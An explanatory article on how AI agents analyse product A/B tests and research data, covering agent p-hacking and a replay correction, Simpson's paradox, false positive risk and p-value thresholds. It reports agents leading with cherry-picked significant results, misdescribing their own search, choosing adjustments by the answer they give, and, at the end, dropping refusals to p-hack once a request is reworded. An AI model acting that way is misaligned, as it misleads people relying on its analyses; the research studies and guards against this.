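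Agents also correct for multiple comparisons inconsistently. In 49 simulated datasets with a real effect on employment, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis every time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the reports and applied no correction in the other nine. As a result, some findings with similar p-values counted as significant in one report but not in another, depending on whether the agent had applied the correction.

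### Replaying the agent

A human analyst can't forget a dataset and start again, but researchers can restart an agent as often as they like. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly the agent's choice depended on the result:

1. They run the agent once on the full data and save its chosen analysis as a program. Say the p-value is 0.04.
2. They draw many random subsamples of the data and run the saved program on each. Subsamples with a p-value of 0.04 or lower are favorable to the analysis.
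3. They restart the agent with the original prompt on favorable and other subsamples, and let it choose an analysis from scratch each time.
4. They count how often it chooses the original analysis again in each group.

If the agent chooses an analysis equally often whether its p-value is low or high, no correction is necessary. If it chooses the analysis more often when the p-value is low, the reported p-value is too small.

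Let u be the reported p-value, a₁ the share of favorable subsamples in which the agent chooses the same analysis, and a₀ the share of other subsamples in which it does. Then

corrected p = u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

Suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.04, and it chooses the same analysis in 75% of subsamples where the result is favorable (p ≤ 0.04) and 30% of the others. If there is no effect, 4% of datasets give a favorable result. The agent therefore reports a favorable result from this analysis in 0.04 × 0.75 = 3% of all datasets and a less favorable one in 0.96 × 0.30 = 28.8%. Of the 31.8% of datasets in which it reports this analysis, 3 / 31.8 = 9.4% have a p-value of 0.04 or less. The corrected p-value is about 0.094, which is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

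The selection multiplier is the corrected p-value divided by the reported one, here 0.094 / 0.04, or about 2.4. The multiplier is 1 when the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result. If the agent never chose the analysis in the less favorable subsamples, the corrected p-value would be 1.

In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in about 10% of favorable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. The median multiplier was 19. The correction reduced the share of significant results from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trials and from 97% to 5.9% in the three published studies. But in 19 of the 99 usable simulated trials, no rerun chose the original analysis, so the researchers could not estimate a correction and counted the result as not significant.

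The replay correction makes real effects harder to detect. When the researchers gave the program a real effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment, a preplanned test of employment detected it 79% of the time. The agent's search followed by the replay correction gave a significant result only 49% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

An agent's account of its search is a poor substitute for replaying the search. Asked for the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare programs, GPT-6-Luna compared six outcomes and called this a "breadth check". In the replays, it chose its original analysis in 79 of 500 favorable subsamples but only 32 of 500 others. Correcting for the search raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

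The multiplier also varies by model and task. In the minimum wage study, it was about 2.0 for GPT-6.1-Sol and 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which usually declined the request to lead with the most statistically compelling result. But in the simulated trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with significant findings 74% of the time. A company therefore can't measure the multiplier on one experiment and use it for the next.

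### Assumptions and costs of the replay

The method assumes that the prompt was written before anyone saw the data and didn't change afterward. If a manager reads the first results and asks, "What about new customers?", the search now includes a human choice that replaying the agent can't reproduce. The prompt can include pressure from the user to find a particular result, but only if that pressure was there from the start.

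The method requires the units in the data to be independent, so in the checkout test each subsample would have to keep all of a user's visits together. In its present form, the method doesn't cover cases where users influence each other, as on a social network.

A correction for multiple comparisons requires the agent to describe its analyses truthfully and judge correctly whether two of them are the same. Even then, the correction can't fix a wrong join or a wrong standard error, because it works only when each p-value would have been valid if the team had chosen that analysis in advance.

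A less obvious assumption is that the agent searches small datasets much as it searches large ones. The simulations used subsamples a tenth the size of the original data. Suppose the shop's page really increases page views slightly. With 200,000 users, the agent may notice this and report page views. With 20,000, the effect may be too small to distinguish from noise and the agent may report something else, a mismatch that more reruns wouldn't fix.

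Finally, the reruns take a lot of computing. The simulations used 240 to 640 reruns for each result, and the minimum wage study used about 3,000. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it.

### An open request and a fixed metric

The rates of 54% to 98% apply to agents that could choose among many outcomes and groups. They don't measure how often an agent would be wrong if the shop asked whether the new page raised the share of users who buy something. The request in the study was much closer to "What did this test improve?"

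In another analysis, Gunsilius and colleagues told GPT-6-Luna to report one regression named in advance, whatever the result. It did so in all 200 reruns, so the multiplier was 1 and the p-value of 0.026 needed no correction.

Fixing the outcome isn't quite enough to prevent excess false positives if the agent can still choose how to analyze it. The eleven models in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* had only one outcome to test, yet they reported too many significant results. They could choose only which pre-experiment facts about users to adjust for to reduce noise, but they saw the p-value after each attempt. Their overall false positive rate was 11.1%, compared with 7.5% for the first adjustment each model chose, before it had seen any results.

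The researchers then released the data in ten batches and made the model commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's outcomes. It could use those outcomes only to improve its analysis of later batches. The rate fell to 6.8%, about the same as with no search. When they reanalyzed the complete data with the adjustments from these runs and reported the most significant result, the rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1% depending on the model.

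Searching among adjustments therefore added about 4 percentage points, far less than the open search for a finding did. The two studies used different models and data, so the difference in what the agents were asked to do may not explain the whole gap. But an agent that can choose only the adjustment has much less to search. Neither study used a real product test or followed a result through to a launch.

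### Simpler remedies for product tests

The shop can decide what to measure before its first test starts, and it can run another test the next week. This makes the problem much easier to solve than in the studies for which Gunsilius and colleagues designed their method, where economists can't repeat an event such as a minimum wage increase from 1992.

The shop should settle on its primary metric, population and method of analysis before the test. If it chose purchases as its only success metric at that point, the p-value of 0.04 in the table above would be significant without a correction, however many other metrics the agent later explored. If it picked purchases out of the five metrics after the test, the p-value would need a correction. The data are the same in both cases, so the platform has to store the choice with a date that neither the team nor the agent can change.

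The platform should also count the comparisons, since the agent's own count is unreliable. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the example of a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight and gets about 100 false positives. The paper describes software in which an agent can't test a hypothesis without updating the statistical record. An experiment platform could do something similar by making its results tool the only source of outcome data and logging every metric, segment and date range the agent requests. The platform has to count requests for charts and averages too, because an agent can use them to decide what to test.

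The readout could then state that a result was the best of 200 comparisons and that about ten would be significant by chance. This would warn readers but wouldn't correct the result, because even a complete log leaves out the comparisons the agent would have made if the data had looked different. For a valid Bonferroni correction, the shop would have to fix the list of metrics and segments before the test. With 200 entries, the significance threshold would be 0.05/200, or 0.00025.

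Anything the agent finds outside the plan should go into a new test. Suppose the best of its 200 results is that the page raised purchases among tablet users, with a p-value of 0.002. If the page had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be 33%. The shop can test the page again on new tablet users, with purchases as the only success metric. If the page does nothing for them, the chance of a significant gain in the new test is 2.5%, no matter how many comparisons the agent made earlier.

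Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, shows how a complete log and fresh data can be used together. Agents searched for better ways to combine forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. They could edit only one program. A separate program that they couldn't change scored every attempt, and a log recorded each one. In three searches totaling 661 attempts, the best methods had errors 14%, 49% and 19% smaller than a simple average of the forecasts.

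Shin then scored each winner once on later data, which hadn't been in the agents' workspace during the search. The first two still beat the simple average, by 5% and 19%, but the third did 9% worse. The search scores couldn't have revealed this, because the third method had looked better than the first. The log also showed that the agents had drifted from an instruction not to combine the original method with others.

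A fresh test takes time, especially for a small segment. If the shop has 10,000 new users in each group every day and a tenth of them use tablets, a test on tablet users would need 190 days to detect an improvement of 0.2 percentage points with 80% power, but only about eight days to detect an improvement of one point. Checking a large claimed gain for tablet users is therefore practical, but if the claimed gain is small, it may be better to keep the current page and test something else.

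## A test whose traffic changed midway: Simpson's paradox

A test can make the worse version look better even if the team measures one metric, waits for the planned end date and doesn't search through segments. This can happen when the traffic split between the groups changes during the test and an analyst pools all the data as if the split had stayed the same.

Companies often change the split on purpose. A new version may have a serious bug, so a team does a ramp-up, showing it to very few users at first and raising the share if nothing breaks. Slides from Microsoft (2009) recommend starting at 0.1% of users and increasing the share in steps to 50%. Serious problems have large effects, so a small group is enough to detect them. But *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) warns that ramp-up makes it easy to pick the wrong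 winner.

### Two good days and a bad total

Microsoft's slides give a simplified example of a site with a million users a day. On Friday the treatment group gets 1% of them, and on Saturday it gets half:

| | Friday | Saturday | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) |
| Treatment | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

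The new version has a higher conversion rate on each day, but its overall rate is 27% lower. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, where the pooled data show one result and every subgroup shows the opposite.

Users convert about half as often on Saturday, and almost the whole treatment group arrived on Saturday. Each total is a weighted average of the two daily rates, and the weights differ between the groups:

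Control: 66.4% × 2.02% + 33.6% × 1.00% = 1.68%

Treatment: 2.0% × 2.30% + 98.0% × 1.20% = 1.22%

The totals therefore mostly compare Friday with Saturday. The pooled difference is about 23 standard errors from zero, so an agent that runs the usual significance test on the totals would report a near-certain loss. A check for sample ratio mismatch (SRM) that uses each day's planned split would pass, because the groups are the right size on both days.

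### Repairing the estimate

To repair the comparison, an analyst gives both groups the same weights. For each group, the adjusted rate is the sum over all periods of

(share of all users who arrived in the period) × (the group's rate in that period).

Half of all users arrived on each day, so the adjusted rate is (2.30% + 1.20%) / 2 = 1.75% for treatment and (2.02% + 1.00%) / 2 = 1.51% for control. The treatment rate is 0.24 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 16%. This adjustment is valid because assignment was random within each day.

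The other common remedy is to discard the ramp and analyze only Saturday, which gives a gain of 0.20 points. In this example, discarding Friday removes only 2% of the treatment group, and the standard error is about 0.02 points. The day-weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.08 points because it gives half its weight to Friday, which had only 10,000 treatment users.

But one Saturday may not represent the whole week. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) recommends a final period of at least seven days if behavior varies by day of the week. Even a week may not be enough, because users keep the version they first saw. Frequent visitors mostly enter the test during the ramp, so the people who enter in the final period are more often occasional visitors.

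For the same reason, the analyst should group users by the day they were assigned, not the day they made a purchase. An agent that selects Saturday's purchases would include visitors who first came on Friday and returned on Saturday, 99% of whom are in the control group.

The bias can also change a decision without a full reversal. The Google blog simulates two million visitors to a fantasy football site, where a new page works better for frequent users and worse for occasional ones. If 10% of users get the new page throughout, the analyst correctly keeps the old one. If the share rises to 50% halfway through, the new page looks better in the pooled data and the analyst launches the worse version. Neither page is better for both kinds of user, so an agent that looks only for a full Simpson's reversal would miss this error.

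A multi-armed bandit changes the split automatically, sending more users to whichever version seems to be winning. In one common method, Thompson sampling, each new user's chance of getting a version equals the current estimated probability that that version is better. The split can then change with every user, so there are no periods with a constant split to compare. On the simulated football site, a simple bandit that treated early and late visitors as alike usually picked the worse page, and in 267 of 300 simulations it also produced fewer sign-ups than an ordinary A/B test.

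The shop can avoid the problem by ramping up the treatment and control groups together. On the first day, it could put 1% of users in each group and leave the rest out of the test. If it later raises both shares to 50%, the two groups will contain the same mix of early and late users, so their totals will be comparable.

### Why "always segment" is bad advice

In the ramp-up example, the daily results are right and the total is wrong. But an agent should not always trust subgroups over totals, because splitting the data in some ways creates a reversal where the total is right.

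Suppose the shop's checkout page offers live chat, and the new version has a larger chat button. Twice as many people use the chat:

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Used chat | 2,000 of 10,000 (20.0%) | 3,200 of 20,000 (16.0%) |
| Did not use chat | 3,000 of 90,000 (3.3%) | 2,000 of 80,000 (2.5%) |
| All users | 5,000 of 100,000 (5.0%) | 5,200 of 100,000 (5.2%) |

The new page harmed nobody, although it seems to reduce purchases both among people who used chat and among people who didn't. In each arm of the test, 10,000 people would use chat with either button, and 20% of them buy something. Another 80,000 would never use it, and 2.5% of them buy something. The remaining 10,000 use chat only if the button is large, as it is on the new page. Of these people, 10% buy something with the small button and 12% with the large one.

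These last 10,000 people count as non-users of chat in the control group and as users in the treatment group. They buy more than the other non-users and less than the other chat users, so moving them lowers both averages. The same problem produced a false gain in both segments of Dmitriev and colleagues' Bing test. Spotify's *What is Simpson's Paradox?* also traces reversals in experiments to treatments that change who is in each segment.

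The formula that corrected the ramp-up example would give a misleading result here. Across both groups, 15% of users used the chat. An agent that weights chat users at 15% and other users at 85% gets purchase rates of 5.8% for control and 4.5% for treatment, and reports that the new page cut purchases by 22%.

The two tables have the same pattern, so an agent can't work out from the counts alone which one to pool. It also has to know when each user's subgroup was determined. The version a person sees can affect whether they use the chat, but not the day of their first visit. As with filters, an agent should stratify only by what was fixed before assignment, such as the date of assignment or the country at the first visit. The device used at checkout doesn't qualify, because someone who finds the new page awkward on a phone may switch to a laptop.

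If the split stays constant, both groups have nearly the same mix of segments that existed before assignment, so Simpson's paradox is practically impossible in a large test. An agent that finds a reversal should therefore suspect a changed split, a segment formed after assignment, or faulty data before explaining the result by users' tastes.

Even valid segments are a poor basis for a launch decision, because searching many of them turns up chance results. Optimizely's help page *Simpson's Paradox* advises customers to use segments to discover possibilities, not to decide what to ship.

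### How well models handle the paradox

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 15 pitfalls of causal inference. In one of the Simpson's paradox datasets, a drug seemed to help patients overall but harmed both the young and the old. Age affected who got the drug, so the correct comparison was within age groups. Each question came in five versions with progressively fewer hints. The easiest named age as the variable to adjust for and asked whether Simpson's paradox was present. The hardest asked only whether the drug affected recovery.

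On these questions, the models scored 30.6% on average when they had to read the raw data and 40.8% when they could write code and interpret its output. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, rose from 46.9% to 76.0%. Some small models scored lower with code because their programs often failed; Mistral 7B fell from 27.4% to 9.1%.

Hints raised scores substantially. Across all 15 pitfalls, o4-mini with code scored 56.7% on the easiest versions and 32.8% on the hardest. A manager who asks an agent whether the checkout page won is unlikely to give it the hint that the traffic split changed on Saturday.

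Models earned points for naming the confounder and explaining the adjustment as well as for correct verdicts, so the scores are not the share of verdicts they got right. Du and colleagues limited the models to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have lowered the scores.

Models can also report Simpson's paradox where there is none. Du and colleagues gave them real data on Dutch research grants and asked whether it showed bias in favor of men. All the models they tested got it wrong, either by treating the raw difference in success rates as bias or by invoking Simpson's paradox. Women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields, so there was no paradox, and the differences within fields were consistent with chance.

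Models can also be too suspicious. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims about associations. An instruction to "watch for Simpson's paradox" might therefore make some agents reject sound results.

Newer models have replaced most of these, and they do much better on related tasks. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models invented stories with matching data. Some tasks asked which variables an analyst must not adjust for, and chat use in the shop's test would be one. All twelve models could work out from a story which variables affected which. On the harder of two exams, GPT-6 Astra got 90% of the questions with discrete answers right, Claude Fable 5.1 got 85%, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 got 65%.

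The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be determined from the data when it couldn't. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. An agent that receives only the two-day totals of 1.68% and 1.22% faces an unanswerable question. It should ask whether the traffic split changed, but it may report a loss instead.

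None of these studies tested a model on an A/B test whose split had changed. Leban and colleagues' stories also describe how the variables are related, while a product log may give only a column name, such as "used_chat". A model that can apply the rule to a story may still fail to check when that column was filled in.

### When a name changes the verdict

The name of a product change can affect how a model analyzes the data. Du and colleagues simulated data on a drink that was either good or bad for health and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", which made four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the name but called the drink beneficial in every case. Each model was right in two cases, but four cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

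Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, ran a larger test on newer models. Four agents analyzed simulated health records in which an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer. Yang labeled the exposure alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or X, without changing the numbers. The records also included follow-up visits and medication use, both measured after the exposure. Adjusting for them, like adjusting for chat use, gave a wrong answer because it made the harm look smaller.

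Claude Opus 4.8 chose an analysis with this faulty adjustment in 6% of runs when the exposure was alcohol and 66% when it was a vaccine. GLM-5.2 did so in 40% of alcohol runs and 72% of vaccine runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 0% and 8%. GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

An analyst with good reason to doubt that vaccines cause cancer can fairly demand stronger evidence that one does, but that doubt doesn't justify adjusting for something that happened after the exposure. Yang also created data in which the exposure had no effect but the same adjustment made it look harmful. Gemini and GLM chose that adjustment in 12% and 20% of runs when the exposure was alcohol, but never when it was the vaccine. This suggests that these two agents chose the method partly because of the answer it gave.

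Clearer instructions helped but did not solve the problem. GLM-5.2 initially found the vaccine harmful in 12% of runs. That share rose to 46% when Yang specified that the goal was the total effect and that the visits and medication came after the exposure. When the exposure was alcohol, GLM-5.2 found it harmful in every run, both before and after this clarification.

Variable names can also lead a model to the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Caliper* (2026), a small older model, Qwen2.5-14B, correctly answered that taking a drug would not increase the chance of freckles. When symbols replaced the words but the numbers stayed the same, it gave the opposite answer. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) reports that four of five models relied less on names as they saw more examples that contradicted what the names suggested.

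In the shop's test, an agent might analyze the same data differently if the new version is called "simplified checkout" instead of "checkout with extra step". The shop could label the versions A and B until the agent has committed to its analysis. The metrics should keep their real names, because the agent needs them to choose the right data.

### Refusing to pool across a change of split

The experiment platform changes the traffic split, so it can automatically record the time and new shares for each change. It should also store the split in effect when each user was assigned. Then, even if an agent doesn't suspect a problem and requests one total for Friday and Saturday, the results tool can reject the request and return the date of the change, the results for each period and the day-weighted estimate.

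Wingify's *Avoiding Misinterpretations in Data Analysis* describes a weaker version of this check. The company's testing platform warns customers who try to change the split of a running test, and shows an alert called "Faulty Experimentation Conduct" if they go ahead. As with SRM warnings, an agent could leave the alert out of its summary, so withholding the total is safer.

The platform can similarly enforce the rule about segments by storing when it recorded each fact about a user. For a launch decision, the tool would break down results only by facts recorded before assignment. The agent could still report chat use as an outcome, since the rise from 10% to 20% of users is a real effect of the new button.

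The log of split changes contains only changes made through the platform. If an engineer sends all phone users to the new page outside the platform, the log will still show a constant split. A daily SRM check, run separately for each type of device, would detect the change.

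## Seven wins out of seven: how much a significant result proves

EMARKETER's *How AI-powered experimentation is transforming ecommerce optimization* (2026) describes a former ecommerce CEO who built a system of agents that invent changes to an online shop, test them and analyze the results. All seven of its tests won. Usually only about 30% of such tests do, and the podcast The Experimentation Edge reports that Fin, which makes a customer service agent, considers a win rate of 20% to 30% healthy. At a 30% win rate, the chance of winning all seven tests is 0.3⁷, or about 0.0002.

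EMARKETER's summary of the case doesn't disclose the number of users, the metrics, the confidence intervals or the rule for ending a test. The agents may simply have had better ideas, but there are other possible explanations, and different data would test each one:

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Better ideas | A repeat of the seven tests on new users |
| Loose stopping | Each test's planned and actual end dates, and how often anyone checked the results |
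| Flattering metrics | The primary metric chosen before each test, and its result |
| Selective telling | A list of every test the agents started, including abandoned ones |

Even if all seven changes worked, the tests often wouldn't all reach significance. A test with 80% power misses one real improvement in five, so the chance of seven significant results would be 0.8⁷, or 21%. The chance would be higher if the effects were very large or the shop had a lot of traffic.

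Checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they are significant probably doesn't explain seven wins out of seven by itself either. With ten checks, a useless change wins about 10% of the time, so the chance that seven useless changes all win is about one in ten million.

Letting the agents choose their metrics freely could have a larger effect. Suppose 30% of changes win on their primary metric, and the agents also count a win on any of 20 other independent metrics. Each remaining change then has about a 40% chance of winning by luck, which raises the win rate to 30% + 70% × 40% = 58%. The chance of seven wins in a row becomes about 2%, roughly a hundred times what it is with the primary metric alone.

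Selective reporting doesn't require anyone to hide a failure. Drew Marconi, who runs the testing software company Intelligems, called the merchant "the all-time leader in win rate on tests", so the merchant stood out among many experimenters. If 1,000 merchants each ran seven tests with a 30% win rate, there would be a 20% chance that at least one won all seven. The merchant himself reports in a newsletter, *3 Sunday Random Thoughts About Creative, Testing, and IRL*, that many tests of supposed best practices brought no gain or even a loss.

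Seven tests are also too few to establish a 100% win rate. *RecSys Factory* (2026), a paper on agents that help run recommendation systems, reports a change that came out ahead in 20 of 20 robustness runs, with a lower bound of 83.9% on the 95% interval for the success rate. The same calculation for seven wins out of seven gives a lower bound of 65%. Even this is too optimistic if someone picked out the merchant because of his record.

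### How many wins are false

A company that runs every test properly will still have some false wins. Their share among all wins is the false positive risk.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. With 80% power, it detects 80 of them. The other 900 have no effect, but at a two-sided threshold of 0.05, 2.5% of them look like significant improvements, which adds about 22 false wins. So about 22% of the company's wins are false, although its threshold is 5%. If s is the share of ideas that work, the formula is

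false positive risk = 0.025 × (1 − s) / (0.025 × (1 − s) + power × s).

Kohavi and colleagues applied it to companies' published success rates. These rates are rough, because companies count successes differently and nobody knows how many of their ideas truly worked.

| Company | Ideas that work | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
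| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Small tests make the problem worse because they detect fewer of the ideas that work, while useless ideas win just as often as in large tests.

These percentages are averages over all wins, and a win that barely passes the threshold is more likely than average to be false. The shop's new checkout page raised purchases by 0.2 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.042. Suppose one in ten of the shop's new pages works, and each page that works raises purchases by 0.28 points, the smallest effect the test can detect with 80% power. A result like this one is about 5.9 times as likely from a page that works as from a useless one. But useless pages are nine times as common, so the chance that this page is useless is 9 / (9 + 5.9), or about 60%. No other assumed effect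 size would bring that chance below 53%. If 30% of the shop's new pages worked, with the same 0.28-point effect, the chance would be about 28%.

An agent that subtracts the p-value from one and reports "96% confidence" would therefore be badly wrong. Kohavi's former team at Airbnb search repeated any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10, which would have included the shop's test.

### Why winning tests exaggerate

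Even when a winning change works, its measured gain is usually too large. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In the shop's test, a measured gain must be at least 0.19 points to be significant. A true gain of 0.1 points reaches that threshold only with luck, about 17% of the time, and the average measured gain in those winning tests is 0.25 points, two and a half times the true gain. With a true gain of 0.28 points, winning tests show an average of 0.31, which is only a small exaggeration. A company that adds up the measured gains from all its winners will therefore overestimate the total.

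Kohavi and colleagues criticize a test that the website GuessTheTest published in 2021 under a headline about a design that increased conversions by 337%. In the control group, 3 of 82 visitors converted (3.7%), compared with 12 of 75 in the treatment group (16.0%), and the p-value was 0.009. The test needed 41,642 visitors per group to detect a relative gain of 10%, which would already be large for one change. With only about 80 visitors per group, its power was 3%. Even if a third of such ideas worked, 63% of wins from tests with that power would be false.

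Kohavi and his coauthors had never seen a gain close to 337% in tens of thousands of tests. A gain that large was implausible before the test, so 80 visitors per group weren't enough just because they could detect one. GuessTheTest later added a note that the test was underpowered and suggested repeating it.

The website had also calculated the test's power after the fact, by treating the observed gain as the true one, and got 97%. Kohavi and colleagues advise against this because "post-hoc power" adds no information beyond the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has a post-hoc power of 50%, however many users the test had. An agent could make the same mistake if a manager asks whether a finished test was large enough. It should calculate power from an effect size that the team chose before the test.

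A surprising gain is a reason to look for errors as well as to test more users. Twyman's law holds that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, applies it to a test that Optimizely ran on its own website. Changing a button from "Get started" to "Watch a demo" appeared to raise the click rate from 0.91% to 1.59%, a gain of 75%. Each group had about 22,000 visitors, but detecting a 5% gain would have taken 688,000. If the true gain were 5%, winning tests of this size would show an average gain of 23%.

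Kohavi suspects a false positive made worse by the winner's curse. He notes that the team may have tested several pages and that the old button was still on the site when he looked. But luck doesn't explain the published numbers well. With that many visitors, an ordinary test of those two click rates gives a p-value below one in a billion, not the published 0.02. The data or the calculation probably contains an error that more visitors wouldn't fix.

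Twyman's law is a reason to check a result, not to reject it. The extreme results that Kohavi uses in his teaching came from tests with enough users, and the most extreme ones held up in several repeats.

### Just below and just above 0.05

With ten fewer buyers in the treatment group, the shop's result would no longer be significant (p = 0.053), but both ends of the 95% interval would fall by only 0.01 points. A team that fixed a threshold in advance may reasonably launch in one case and not the other. But an agent that reports "the page increased purchases" in one case and "the page had no effect" in the other gives conflicting descriptions of nearly identical evidence.

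McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether models make this mistake. They described an invented trial in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B, and changed only the p-value. One question asked whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on Drug A, with "it cannot be determined" among the options. Another asked which drug the model would advise doctors to prescribe. The researchers asked each question 100 times for each p-value. They tested twelve models in August and September 2024 and later added OpenAI's o3-mini. The table shows how often six of the thirteen models chose Drug A:

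| Model | Prediction, p = 0.049 | Prediction, p = 0.051 | Advice, p = 0.049 | Advice, p = 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 100 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With a flat prior, the probability that Drug A is better is 97.55% at the lower p-value and 97.45% at the higher one. A cautious analyst could defend answering "it cannot be determined" in both cases, but not changing the answer between them.

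Some models even misread plain averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told that one group of patients had lived 8.2 months on average and another 7.5. It identified the higher average in all 100 trials when the p-value was 0.049. When the p-value was 0.051, it never did so unless the answer options specified that they were only about the patients in the study.

Warnings in the prompt mostly failed. McShane and colleagues added the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values to the prompt, including one that says decisions shouldn't depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. GPT-4o's score on the prediction question at a p-value of 0.051 fell from 31 to 3, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 100 to 0. The researchers suggest that the principles may have drawn more attention to the p-value. Adding only the principle about thresholds raised o3-mini's score from 0 to 37, still far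 below its 100 at 0.049.

People make these mistakes too, and models learn from what people write. McShane and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6 of the 30 instructors who taught statistics recognized that six statements about a p-value were all false.

All thirteen models are old, but 2026 studies found related errors in newer ones. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions about scientific data. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 93% to 95% of the open-ended descriptive questions correctly, but only about two thirds of those that required a statistical inference. Across all 15 models, the first error in 10.2% of inference tasks came at the conclusion, which Shi and colleagues attribute to misjudged significance. In another 23.0%, it came earlier, when the model chose or applied a statistical method.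 Both rates include some weak models, and none of the questions concerned product tests.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an agent that seemed to read high p-values as strong evidence. Asked to rate from 0 to 100 the evidence that humans lose teeth more often than other primates do, the agent answered 60. None of its three comparisons was significant (p = 0.08, 0.15 and 0.68), and the one with the lowest p-value went against the claim. This single example shows little about how often agents make this mistake.

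As in the eye study, getting the same answer twice doesn't mean it is right. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models had to pick out genes that passed a significance threshold. They gave nearly the same answer every time, but some of those answers shared no genes with the correct list.

A company can easily test its own agent by giving it the same readout many times, with a p-value of 0.049 in half the copies and 0.051 in the other half, and comparing the summaries. If the description of the evidence differs between the two halves, the agent has the problem that McShane and colleagues found.

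### Two summaries of the checkout test

An agent could summarize the shop's result like this:

> The new checkout page is a winner. It increased purchases by 4%, and we can be 96% confident that the improvement is real. We recommend launching it to all users.

The rates and the p-value behind this summary are correct, but the 96% is a misreading of the p-value, and the summary presents an uncertain 4% as a fact. A better summary would be:

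> Purchases rose from 5.0% to 5.2% of users, a gain of 0.2 percentage points (95% interval: 0.007 to 0.393; p = 0.042). Before the test, the team decided that the page had to add at least 0.1 points to justify its upkeep, and the true gain could be smaller than that. About one in ten of our earlier pages worked, and at that rate this result has about a 60% chance of being a false positive. We recommend repeating the test before launch.

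The second summary adds the interval, the success rate of earlier ideas and the smallest effect worth having. The platform should block any summary missing any of these, as Meta's template tool rejects a report with a missing section. Ordinary code should fill in the numbers, so that the agent can't choose a success rate that suits the result.

Some platforms already collect part of this information. Booking.com asks experimenters for the smallest effect of interest when they set up a test, and Microsoft's platform uses past experiments to estimate the probability that a change has an effect.

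Comparing a significant gain with the smallest effect worth having can also show that the gain doesn't justify a launch. If the shop had two million users per group and measured a gain of 0.05 points, the p-value would be about 0.02. But the interval would run from 0.007 to 0.093 points, below the 0.1 points needed to justify the page's upkeep.

The success rate is harder to determine, because a company knows how many of its tests won but not how many of its ideas worked. If all the tests had the same power, the company can estimate the success rate as

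(win rate − 0.025) / (power − 0.025).

With 10 wins in 100 tests and 80% power, this gives an estimated success rate of 9.7%. The estimate will be too high if peeking or a free choice of metrics produced some of the wins. A company with only a few past tests could instead report the false positive risk for success rates of 8% and 33%, the lowest and highest published.

Repeating the checkout test with another 100,000 users per group would take ten days at the shop's usual traffic. If the page won again, the false positive risk would fall from about 60% to about 5%. The second test would also give a fairer estimate of the gain, as long as the shop reports it whether or not it is significant.

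## Agents asked for a particular result: re-analyses of published studies

If the shop repeats its checkout test and the second result is disappointing, someone may ask the agent to look again for evidence that the page works. Some of Meta's users made requests like this, but the company didn't report how often the requests succeeded. Several studies from 2026 measured how agents respond to such pressure by giving them data from published research and varying the instructions. The studies didn't use product tests, but one dataset came from a randomized trial, which an analyst handles much like an A/B test.

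### Four studies with little or no effect

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data from four political science studies that had found little or no effect. Each set of instructions combined one of two descriptions of the research with one of four levels of pressure to find a significant result. They did 640 runs, about ten for each combination of agent, study and instructions.

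*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions. When the researchers asked directly for a significant result, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. Rewording the request could weaken these refusals, and the agents then searched through many versions of the analysis.

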